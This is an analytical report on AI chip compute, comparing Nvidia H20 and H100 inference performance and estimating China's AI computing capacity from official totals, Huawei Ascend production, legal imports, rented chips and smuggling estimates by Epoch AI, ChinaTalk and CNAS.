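A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights (the numbers set by training) from memory. *Memory-Bound Inference* gives the example of a small model with 7 billion weights, which take up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so reading the weights once takes 4.2 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 238 tokens a second. The arithmetic for each token would take about 0.014 milliseconds, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

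The H20 has faster memory, at 4.0 terabytes a second, so it reads the same weights in 3.5 milliseconds and can give a single user about 286 tokens a second. It is 20% faster than the H100 at this task, although it has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed.

The H100 regains its advantage when many people use the model at once, because a chip can read the weights once for the whole group but must do the arithmetic separately for each user. In this simplified example, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 users on the H20 and about 295 on the H100. The H20 is faster up to about 44 users. Beyond 295, the H100 is 6.7 times as fast.

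The H20 again has the advantage when conversations or documents are long. The chip has to store a separate cache of earlier text for each user and read it for every new token, and grouping users does not reduce that work. The H20 also has more room for these caches, with 96 gigabytes of memory compared with the H100's 80.

China's 1.5 million H20s could therefore be equivalent to anywhere from 224,000 H100s, if arithmetic speed is the limit, to about 1.8 million, if memory speed is. ChinaTalk uses the lower figure but acknowledges that the H20 is arguably the better chip for serving models. The lower figure suits estimates of training capacity but would badly understate how many users China could serve.

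### Measures designed for inference

Erich Grunewald, a researcher on AI chips, forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026, in units of Nvidia's B300, an upgraded B200. Comparing chips by arithmetic speed, he estimated about 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 150,000 to 600,000. When chips were compared by a measure suited to inference instead, the same forecast came to about 670,000, above the top of that interval.

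Grunewald expected about 60% of the arithmetic total to come from Nvidia's H200, which has roughly 40% of a B300's 8-bit speed but 60% of its memory speed. A measure that gives more weight to memory therefore makes a fleet of H200s look larger.

Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced a more elaborate measure for Epoch AI in November 2026, the Inference Performance Index. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the calculation. The index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model carries out long tasks. Each request has 262,000 tokens of earlier text in the cache and about 1,000 new tokens to process. The result depends on how much memory the chip has, how fast it can read that memory, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and whether it can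 use low-precision numbers.

On this index, one GB300 (a B300 sold in a system with Nvidia's own central processor) counts as eight H200s, compared with about two and a half by 8-bit speed. In mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, had 50% of the world's AI computing capacity by peak arithmetic speed but 73% by the index. Blackwell chips therefore scored 2.7 times as high on the index per unit of arithmetic speed as the average of all other chips.

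Grunewald's measure and Epoch's index are both meant for inference, but they change the H200's weight in opposite directions. Grunewald's measure roughly doubled a total made up mostly of H200s. Epoch's index cuts each H200 from about 40% of a GB300 to 12.5%, so the same purchases would look smaller beside a fleet of new American chips. "Adjusted for inference" is therefore too vague for comparing countries, and the estimator needs to say which workload the adjustment assumes.

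The index also leaves out how mature the software is and how efficient a particular model is. When Epoch tested the index with the Kimi K3 model, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. That result does not show whether the eightfold ratio is wrong, because the ratio would still hold if an H200 also achieved half its predicted output.

The 4.6-fold annual growth that Li derived from the index in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* needs similar care. The 90% interval is 4.2 to 5.1, but much of the growth comes from a single change of chip generation, and Epoch expects growth to slow. The next change, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, should multiply inference capacity per chip by about 2.2, compared with 8 for the previous one.

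### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes a national figure for "intelligent computing power", its term for AI computing capacity, in EFLOPS (10^18 operations a second). One EFLOPS of dense 16-bit arithmetic equals about 1,011 H100s. If the official figures refer to 8-bit arithmetic or to sparse 16-bit ratings, the same total represents half as many H100s.

| Date | Official total, EFLOPS | H100e if dense 16-bit | H100e if 8-bit or sparse 16-bit |
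|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | 797,000 | 398,000 |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 1,608,000 | 803,000 |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 1,903,000 | 951,000 |

The June figure probably assumes 16-bit precision, but the official statements leave some doubt. Xiong Jijun, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, announced the figure at a conference in August 2025. The passage of his remarks reported in 环球网's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) does not state a precision. Gu's People's Daily article, *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (2025), repeats the ministry's number, also without a precision. The label "FP16", meaning 16-bit, appears in a secondary source, Tao's *China's AI compute centers* (2025), written for the consultancy Sinolytics. An unsigned repost, *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, applies the same label to a later official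 total of 2,450 EFLOPS for July 2026.

CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the December figure comes from a different agency, the National Data Administration. Combining the two agencies' numbers produces an odd growth curve. The industry ministry reported 748 EFLOPS for March 2025 and 788 for June, a rise of 5% in three months. The data agency's December figure is twice the ministry's June figure and 53% above the 1,037 EFLOPS that, according to Tao, the market research firm IDC had projected for the end of the year.

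China may have built data centres that fast, but the agencies may also have counted different facilities. It is safer to compare only the industry ministry's figures. Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the ministry's total for March 2026, which is 2.5 times its total for March 2025.

The coverage of the totals is harder to establish than their precision. CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry, excluded Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan from an earlier national count in its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index*. If the current totals cover the same area, they also omit the chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia and elsewhere.

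Installed capacity can also be idle. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025) found that the use of AI computing centres varied widely, and that those led by local governments and state-owned platforms in particular needed to deliver more value. So 1.6 million H100e is a reasonable conversion of the December total, but there is a substantial chance that the true figure is half that. The estimate is also weak evidence of how much compute Chinese AI developers use.

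### The claim of hidden computing power

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post compared the ministry's 1,882 EFLOPS with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The article, republished by The Star as *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), reported that some experts saw a possible "dark pool" of compute. It also warned that the two figures were not directly comparable.

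A ratio of 6,000 implies that China's listed supercomputers add up to about 0.31 exaflops. The Top500 measures speed on a test that uses 64-bit numbers, while the ministry's total almost certainly refers to lower-precision arithmetic. The article estimates that the ministry's total would be 120 to 230 exaflops on the Top500's standard. Mixing the two measures therefore inflated the ratio by a factor of 8 to 16, and the corrected ratio is roughly 400 to 700.

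The correction may still be too small. An H100 is about 15 times as fast at 16 bits as at 64, which fits the article's range, but an H20 is about 148 times as fast. The more H20s there are in the Chinese total, the lower its 64-bit equivalent. The Top500 also uses speeds measured in a test, whereas national totals of this kind normally add up rated speeds.

Most of the remaining gap arises because the Top500 lists only machines whose owners choose to enter them, and commercial data centres full of AI chips have little reason to run a 64-bit test for a ranking. Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the list, says China has also stopped submitting its most advanced supercomputers, so some of the gap is due to secrecy.

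The same comparison would make the United States look secretive too, so a large ratio is not evidence of a hidden stockpile. If about 72% of the 20 million H100e sold worldwide by the end of 2025 went to the United States, the AI chips there had a combined 16-bit speed of about 14,000 EFLOPS. That is nearly 8,000 times the speed of El Capitan, the American machine at the top of the list. Adding the other American entries would reduce the ratio.

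### From revenue to a world total

The figure of 20 million H100e also depends on estimates, because chip makers rarely disclose how many chips they sell. For Nvidia, Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with the company's reported quarterly revenue, divides it among chip models using remarks from Nvidia's earnings announcements, and then divides each model's share by its estimated price.

The number of H20s sold, for example, can be estimated by dividing Nvidia's revenue from the chip by its price. Nvidia earned $102.3 billion from AI computing products between February 2024 and January 2025, and about 13% of that, $13.3 billion, came from H20s. Epoch puts their price between $10,000 and $15,000, with a geometric mean of about $12,200, which implies 1.09 million chips. Nvidia sold another $4.6 billion worth the following quarter, before the American government stopped the sales. At about $11,400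 each, that adds 400,000. The total of 1.49 million almost exactly matches ChinaTalk's number, as expected, because ChinaTalk used Epoch's data. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed price, since the first year's sales would be 1.33 million chips at $10,000 each but only 890,000 at $15,000.

Epoch has to use different evidence for other manufacturers. For Google's TPUs, it estimates how much Google pays Broadcom and what each chip costs. Amazon disclosed a volume for one of its chips. For Huawei, Epoch combines the estimates of outside analysts. The world total therefore mixes fairly reliable numbers with much weaker ones.

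Nvidia's disclosures provide a partial check on Epoch's model. Jensen Huang said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) outside China through October 2025, and the model gives 4.3 million. That excess offsets most of the model's shortfall in Blackwell chips, so its total chip count is only 2% too low. In H100e, the model is about 7% too low, because each missing Blackwell chip counts for about 2.5 Hoppers.

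The agreement on Hopper is also weaker evidence than it looks. Huang put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, or $25,000 a chip, while Epoch allocated about $126 billion of revenue to Hopper. Epoch raised its assumed Hopper prices for 2024 and 2025 partly to take account of Huang's figure for the number of chips, so his disclosure is not an independent test of the result. The Blackwell comparison is a better test, and the model's estimate there was off by 15%.

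Estimators can also introduce errors after running the sales model. Epoch's separate dataset on chip ownership assigns Nvidia's chips to named companies and puts the remainder under "Other". Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that until 15 April 2026 Epoch had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips when calculating the remainder. If the world had 100 chips, with 5 belonging to Oracle and 60 to other named companies, "Other" should be 35. Without the subtraction it would be 40, bringing the total to 105.

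The double count added around 1 million H100e, or about 5% of the world total, to the ownership dataset. The sales dataset did not contain the error, and the correction made the two totals consistent again. Comparing the totals can reveal chips that Epoch has assigned twice, but not a wrong price in the sales model, because the ownership figures start from the same sales estimate.

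## How many AI chips does Huawei make?

Estimates of how many AI chips Huawei made in 2025 range from 200,000 or fewer to 1 million. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips and sells them under the name Ascend. Its main products that year were the 910B, which has one processor die, and the 910C, which joins two. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022, so both sides of the debate over these export controls have used Huawei's output as evidence.

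### The figures for 2025

The lowest figure is from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, who said in June 2025 that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips. TrendForce's *Huawei Advances, but U.S. Reportedly States China's Advanced Chip Output Limited* (2025) describes these as the kind used in AI training or smartphones. A total that included phone chips would be far too low, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones. At a hearing on 12 June, a congressman asked what the number covered. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, replied that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", as Zafar reports in *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. His answer made clear which company and product he meant, but not whether the capacity included foreign parts that Huawei already held.

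TrendForce also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei planned to deliver more than 800,000 910Bs and 910Cs in 2025. An analyst at Mizuho Securities forecast shipments of 700,000, including the older 910A, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). In September, SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000 chips, of which 653,000 were 910Cs (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, 2025). The highest figure is from Nvidia, which expected Huawei to sell 1 million AI chips in 2025, according to The Wire China, which reviewed a report Nvidia gave the US government.

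| Estimator | Figure for 2025 | What it measures | Models | Dies or packaged chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | At most 200,000 | Production capacity | Ascend | Unclear |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | Forecast shipments | 910A, 910B, 910C | Probably packaged |
| Wall Street Journal | Over 800,000 | Planned deliveries | 910B, 910C | Probably packaged |
| SemiAnalysis | 805,000 | Shipments, partly forecast | 653,000 910Cs, the rest mainly 910Bs | Packaged |
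| Nvidia's report | 1 million | Forecast sales | Unclear | Probably packaged |

A company can't normally make more chips than it has capacity for, or sell many more than it makes unless it has stock left over. The Commerce Department's capacity figure should therefore be the highest in the table if everyone is counting the same thing. Confusion between dies and packages would not explain why it is lower than the Journal's figure. Even if the Journal's 800,000 were all dies for 910Cs, which use two each, they would make 400,000 chips, twice the department's maximum.

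### From wafers to finished chips

An estimate of production starts with the number of wafers. Each die in a 910C measures about 665 square millimetres, according to Epoch AI, so a 30 cm wafer has room for roughly 80 of them. Many will be defective. If defects are scattered at random with density D, the share of dies of area A that have none is:

Yield = e^(−D × A)

Large dies therefore fail much more often than small ones. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a yield of 70%. At the same defect density, an 800-square-millimetre die would have a yield of only 12%. The formula gives 18% for a 910C die and 35% for the 400-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950. Huawei probably made the new dies smaller to improve yield.

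Mizuho put the 910C's yield at about 30%, which would give 24 good dies per wafer, enough for 12 two-die packages. If one package in five fails during assembly, as Epoch AI assumes, a wafer produces between nine and ten finished 910Cs. Making 800,000 a year would take about 7,000 wafers a month, or 12,000 if the yield is 18%.

SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's dies in China. Patel and colleagues estimated that SMIC could process at least 45,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. Phone chips and other companies' AI chips compete for this capacity, but Huawei would need only 15% to 26% of it. Patel and colleagues concluded that the 200,000 figure was "significantly off the mark".

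The number of dies is only an upper limit, because each 910C also needs 128 gigabytes of HBM, or eight stacks of 16 gigabytes. The number of finished chips depends on whichever part runs out first:

Finished 910Cs = packaging yield × the smaller of (dies ÷ 2) and (HBM stacks ÷ 8)

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, most of it before American export controls took full effect at the end of 2024. Samsung alone shipped 7 million in the month between the controls' announcement and the compliance deadline. The stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs, before packaging losses. Patel and colleagues expected the Chinese memory maker CXMT to produce only about 2 million more stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They estimated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs that year if it had memory for all the dies, but only about 300,000 with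 the memory it was likely to have.

These forecasts are easy to confuse. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire gives SemiAnalysis' estimate for 2025 as up to 1.5 million dies but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips. But the September article by Patel and colleagues gives 805,000 finished chips for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. McGuire also calls 800,000 chips double the highest public estimates, although SemiAnalysis and the Journal had already published figures of about that size.

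### Dies from Taiwan

TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, made more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei. Huawei obtained them through another Chinese company, Sophgo, in violation of American export controls. Patel and colleagues say that Huawei's production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without this "die bank".

Huawei could have built all its 2024 and 2025 chips from the stockpile, without dies from SMIC, although SemiAnalysis thinks that it used dies from both manufacturers. If the 805,000 chips of 2025 included 653,000 910Cs, they contained about 1.46 million dies. SemiAnalysis estimates another 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs, which adds between 0.5 and 0.76 million dies. With packaging losses of 20%, Huawei would have needed between 2.5 and 2.8 million dies for the two years.

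The House Select Committee on China (2025) noted in a letter to Lutnick that TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart to analyse them, had found TSMC dies and Samsung and SK Hynix memory in the 910C. The teardown shows that the examined chips contained foreign parts, but not what share of all 910Cs did.

The foreign parts may explain why the Commerce Department's figure differs from the others. Huawei could have had the capacity to make 200,000 chips a year from Chinese dies and memory while shipping 800,000 chips built largely from foreign stock. Kessler's reported answer does not confirm that he meant this, and a listener would reasonably have taken "production capacity" to mean Huawei's total. If he did mean this, his figure would be useful for judging what Huawei can sustain under export controls, but a poor guide to how many new chips Chinese companies received in 2025.

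The stockpile can also make estimates too high. Nvidia's report cited a Reuters article about 2 to 3 million "AI chips" that TSMC had made for Huawei. If these were the dies in SemiAnalysis' count, Huawei could make at most 1 to 1.5 million 910Cs from them. Adding the dies to annual sales would also count many of them twice, because Huawei was already selling chips that contained them.

### Evidence from after the end of the year

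The best evidence for 2025 is IDC's count, which put Huawei's shipments in China at about 812,000 AI chips, according to a Reuters report carried by Khaleej Times, *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026). This fits the Journal's and SemiAnalysis' figures, but it is about four times the Commerce Department's maximum and 19% below the number in Nvidia's report.

However, IDC's category may be broader than Ascend 910s. IDC also reported 2.2 million Nvidia cards shipped in China that year, several times the roughly 400,000 H20s that Nvidia sold there in the last quarter before the ban. IDC must have included cheaper cards or cards that reached China by other routes, so its Huawei total might also include less capable products.

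Huawei's revenue provides a rough check on the chip counts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* puts its 2025 revenue from AI processors at $7.5 billion. That is about $9,200 per chip if Huawei sold 812,000 chips, or $37,500 per chip if it sold 200,000. Nvidia received about $25,000 on average for its faster Hopper chips, so the total is very unlikely to be 200,000. The revenue is also consistent with 1 million chips, at a believable $7,500 each.

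Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 chips in 2025, but the estimate adds little independent support because the Huawei figures in Epoch AI's sales dataset come from outside analysts.

The split between models is less certain than the total. MEXC News' *Huawei's aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia's market dominance*, which relays a Bloomberg report, says Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, twice as many as in 2025. That implies 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis' figure of 653,000. The total could still be about 800,000 if the other chips were mostly 910Bs, but a 910B is less than half as powerful as a 910C.

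### Adjusting for quality

Huawei's AI chip output looks much smaller relative to Nvidia's when measured in computing power instead of number of chips. Nvidia made about 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, so 800,000 Huawei chips would be 18% as many. McGuire calculated that if all 800,000 were 910Cs, they would have 5.3% of the processing power of Nvidia's output. A rough check gives a similar answer. The 910C's specified arithmetic speed is about 77% of an H100's, so 800,000 of them equal about 616,000 H100s. If four-fifths of Nvidia's chips were Blackwells, each worth about 2.5 H100s, and the rest were Hoppers, its output equalled 9.9 million H100s. Huawei's output would then be 6% of Nvidia's.

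This estimate is generous because it assumes Huawei made no 910Bs. With SemiAnalysis' mix of models, McGuire's 5.3% falls to about 4.8%, and with the mix implied by Bloomberg's report it falls to about 3.5%. Performance in practice may be lower still. McGuire cites research by the Chinese developer DeepSeek which found that a 910C performs 60% as well as an H100.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are slower, so their combined arithmetic speed equals that of 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's, or less than 4%. Taking the high end of Epoch's interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia raises that share to only 6%. The uncertainty about Huawei's production therefore matters much less for comparing it with Nvidia than for estimating how much compute is available in China.

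### Nvidia's report and its critics

Nvidia had a clear interest in making Huawei look strong. It gave its report to the Trump administration while urging the government to let it sell advanced chips to China. The report said that Huawei's production and sales would "soar" if Nvidia stayed out of the Chinese market, and that Huawei's stockpile and SMIC's growing capacity gave it "the flexibility to satisfy global AI chip demand". In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China.

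Nvidia used existing estimates for the report rather than doing new modelling. According to The Wire China, these came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, from SemiAnalysis, and from Wall Street firms including Bernstein and Morgan Stanley. Nvidia estimated that Huawei sold 200,000 to 450,000 chips in 2024, below SemiAnalysis' estimate of 507,000. Because Nvidia combined a low figure for 2024 with a high one for 2025, its report implied that Huawei's sales had at least doubled in a year. SemiAnalysis' figures imply growth of about 60%.

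The claim about global demand is much harder to defend than the sales figures. By McGuire's method, even 1 million 910Cs would have had less than 7% of the processing power of Nvidia's 2025 output. The Wire China also quotes Lennart Heim, an independent researcher, who asks why Huawei would have gone to TSMC if it could make so many chips in China.

Nvidia declined to comment on the report, but its spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale was a fact, and pointed to leading Chinese models that run well on domestic hardware. That is a reasonable argument that Huawei's chips are useful, but it is not evidence of how many Huawei can make.

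Several of the critics also have positions to defend. McGuire helped design the American controls as a government official, and his article argues for keeping them. Gregory Allen, an export-control specialist who told The Wire China that Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress, also supports the controls. Heim accuses Nvidia of using technical terms to confuse people, though he accepts that there are good arguments against export controls.

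Someone's position on export controls does not determine which estimate they prefer. A low estimate suggests that the controls are working, while a high one can support tightening them. SemiAnalysis wants stricter controls on memory, and its estimate for 2025 was four times the government's. Kessler's low figure supported the case that the controls were limiting Huawei, but he warned Congress against taking "too much comfort" from it and said that China was catching up quickly.

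By December, officials were using a far higher number. Tom's Hardware's *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* relays a Bloomberg report that officials had concluded Huawei could make "a few million" 910Cs in 2026. That estimate reportedly contributed to the decision to allow H200 sales. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, replied that it was far from clear China could make the 910C at scale without TSMC, and asked Lutnick for the evidence behind the decision. The two government figures cover different years, so they do not strictly contradict each other. But 2 million 910Cs would need 16 million stacks of HBM, more than the foreign stockpile.

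### Production in 2026

Patel and colleagues had expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025, because the foreign memory would run out. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million is nearly double the 2025 total. Epoch reached it by working out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Chips | Memory | Estimated number in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory | 750,000 |
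| Ascend 910C | Old stockpile, preserved in part by smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Epoch's estimate for the 910C depends heavily on assumptions about the stockpile. Epoch starts with 13 million stacks, or 208 million gigabytes, and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, about 166 million gigabytes. It then subtracts about 122 million gigabytes for the roughly 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs built in late 2024 and 2025, allowing for packaging losses of 20%. The remaining 45 million gigabytes could supply 280,000 finished 910Cs after the same losses. Epoch adds another 150,000 because it thinks smuggled memory replaced some of the stockpiled memory in 2025, but it calls its estimates of smuggling highly speculative.

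SemiAnalysis seems to have been roughly right about Chinese HBM, since its forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 chips is close to Epoch's figure of 240,000. Much of the difference comes from the 950PR, which Huawei appears to have designed to avoid the HBM shortage. As a result, the 950PR's memory is only half as fast as the 910C's. Without the old stockpile, smuggled HBM and the 950PR, Huawei's 2026 output would have about 0.5% of the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's.

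Other evidence supports large growth in 2026, though it doesn't confirm the figure of 1.5 million chips. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million, but this is not fully independent of Epoch's estimate, which includes 750,000 950PR chips based on a report of Huawei's plans. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei also expects its AI chip revenue to rise to about $12 billion. At the 2025 average price of $9,200 a chip, that would be about 1.3 million chips.

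Huawei acknowledged at its annual conference in September 2026 that it could not meet demand, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, said that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but gave no sales figures. This is weak evidence of Huawei's output, because Nvidia's sales there have collapsed. Xu also said that Huawei had no plans for large-scale exports because demand within China exceeded supply, according to *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc*. Huawei could gain by exaggerating demand for its chips, but it would have little reason to turn away foreign customers if it had the capacity to supply the world.

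## How much AI compute does China have, including smuggled and rented chips?

Chinese companies have access to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents (H100e) of computing power, according to the most detailed public count, which Aqib Zakaria wrote for ChinaTalk in April 2026. He counted chips that China had bought legally, smuggled in, made at home or rented in other countries. Huawei's chips provide only about a quarter of the total.

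| Source of chips | Estimate, H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8–4.8 million** |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. The H800 accounts for a quarter of it. American rules of October 2022 restricted chips partly by how fast they exchange data with each other, so Nvidia designed the H800 with slower links than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed. Chinese companies could buy it for only about a year before the rules tightened. The 116,000 H800s they bought have half as much computing power as the 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold them later.

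Huawei supplied about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e from Chinese manufacturers. Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but each counts as 15% of an H100, so together they add only 70,500 H100e.

The interval for the total is probably too wide, given the four ranges behind it. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four low ends (1.75 million) and the four high ends (4.8 million). Adding the ends is correct only if all four estimates err in the same direction. If their errors were independent, some would cancel, and the 90% interval would run from roughly 2.2 million to 4 million. But the four ranges may be too narrow. ChinaTalk does not subtract chips that have burned out, and some of its figures for smaller manufacturers stop in mid-2025. It says it is confident only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

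### Estimating smuggling from both ends

Smuggling in these estimates means physically moving restricted chips into China in breach of American export rules. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, produced the earliest of the main estimates, which was about 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90% interval from about 20,000 to 800,000. ChinaTalk used their figure for 2024 and ran its own simulation for 2025, which gave a median of 312,000 H100e. ChinaTalk had raised that estimate by 30%, from 240,000, because American prosecutors charged people at Supermicro, an American server maker, over the diversion of Nvidia chips.

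Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. One estimate is based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain, which Epoch calls diversion, and the other on buyers in China obtaining them, usually from resellers. Every smuggled chip goes through both steps, so the estimates should roughly agree if both are sound.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI collected allegations from indictments and news investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases account for almost 90% of the H100e:

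- Prosecutors say that Supermicro employees arranged the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China. The servers held about 141,000 H100e. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million worth to China, and the case is still before the courts.
- Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites. The difference of 50,000 chips, most of them Blackwells, comes to about 111,000 H100e. Nvidia has vouched for Megaspeed's data centres.

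Epoch AI does not assume that all these chips reached China. Its model allows for $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, and for anywhere between none and all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It then takes off about 20% for inaccurate reports and scales the result up for smuggling that nobody noticed:

Smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

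If three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of the Megaspeed chips and all the others reached China, they add up to about 191,000 H100e, or 153,000 after the discount for inaccurate reports. If reports cover a quarter of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of 530,000, with a 90% interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million.

The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, as CNAS had done. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips. The geometric means of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips per seller, which gives roughly 118,000 chips. Some companies arrange their own smuggling, so Epoch AI assumes that resellers handle about 82% of the trade. Dividing by that share raises the total to about 144,000 chips, close to the CNAS estimate.

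The simulation also needs an assumption about how much sellers' volumes vary together. Drawing each seller's volume independently makes the market total look far more precise than it is, because high and low draws cancel, while drawing one average volume and applying it to every seller makes the total vary too much. Epoch AI uses a random factor shared by all sellers and adds some individual variation. For the months after the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025, it also allows for much larger sellers, because the Financial Times reported that one, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth of chips in that period.

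The resale-side estimate is about 700,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) through 2025, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Epoch AI blends the two sides to get its headline estimate of 660,000 H100e, with an interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

### Chips or H100e?

The published estimates are closer in chips than in computing power. Epoch AI compares them as follows, with 90% intervals in brackets:

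| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | Uses CNAS | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| Chips, both years | – | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) |
| H100e, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses CNAS | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| H100e, 2025 | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
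| H100e, both years | – | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Over the two years, Epoch AI's median is 23% higher than ChinaTalk's in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because the two make different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, so its figures for that year average 1.7 H100e per chip, compared with 1.4 for ChinaTalk's. There is good evidence for a large share of Blackwells. The Financial Times described the B200 as the most sought-after and widely available chip on the Chinese black market, and the Supermicro indictment also covers B200s.

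ChinaTalk also made a small conversion error for 2024. It counted the CNAS estimate of 140,000 chips as 140,000 H100e, although CNAS assumed that about a third of them were older, slower A100s. Using CNAS's mix of chips, the 2024 figure is 103,000 H100e, and ChinaTalk's total falls from 452,000 to about 415,000.

### The guess about undetected smuggling

The diversion estimate depends mostly on what share of smuggling has been discovered. The rough calculation above gives 1.5 million H100e if that share is 10% and 190,000 if it is 80%. This eightfold range is almost as wide as Epoch AI's whole interval for diversion, so the other uncertainties matter much less.

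There is little direct evidence for the detection rate. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25% draws on studies of tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25%, and corporate fraud, where the figure is 33%. Epoch AI prefers these comparisons to drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often find the earlier shipments in the accounts. That is a good reason to expect a higher rate than for drugs, but it doesn't support 25% in particular. The two huge cases could mean that investigators have already found most of the trade, since large operations are harder to hide, or that several others of the same size remain hidden.

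The main text gives the 90% interval for the detection rate as 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%. The difference mainly affects the low end of the estimate, which in the rough calculation is 190,000 H100e at a rate of 80% and 255,000 at 60%. The median and the high end barely change, because both versions have a median rate near 25% and start at 10%.

The scaling also makes the result sensitive to single cases. With a 20% discount and a 25% detection rate, each H100e that investigators allege was smuggled adds 3.2 to the estimate. The rough total of about 610,000 would fall to 435,000 if all of Megaspeed's missing chips were found in a warehouse outside China, and rise to 790,000 if all of them had reached China.

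Epoch AI's headline estimate, which combines the diversion and resale estimates, has a narrower interval than either one. The top of the interval is about 9 times the bottom for diversion and 10 times for resale, but only 5.5 times for the combined estimate. The combined interval is narrower because Epoch AI averages a random draw from each estimate, and a high draw from one often offsets a low draw from the other. The reduction is close to what one would expect if the errors in the two estimates were completely independent.

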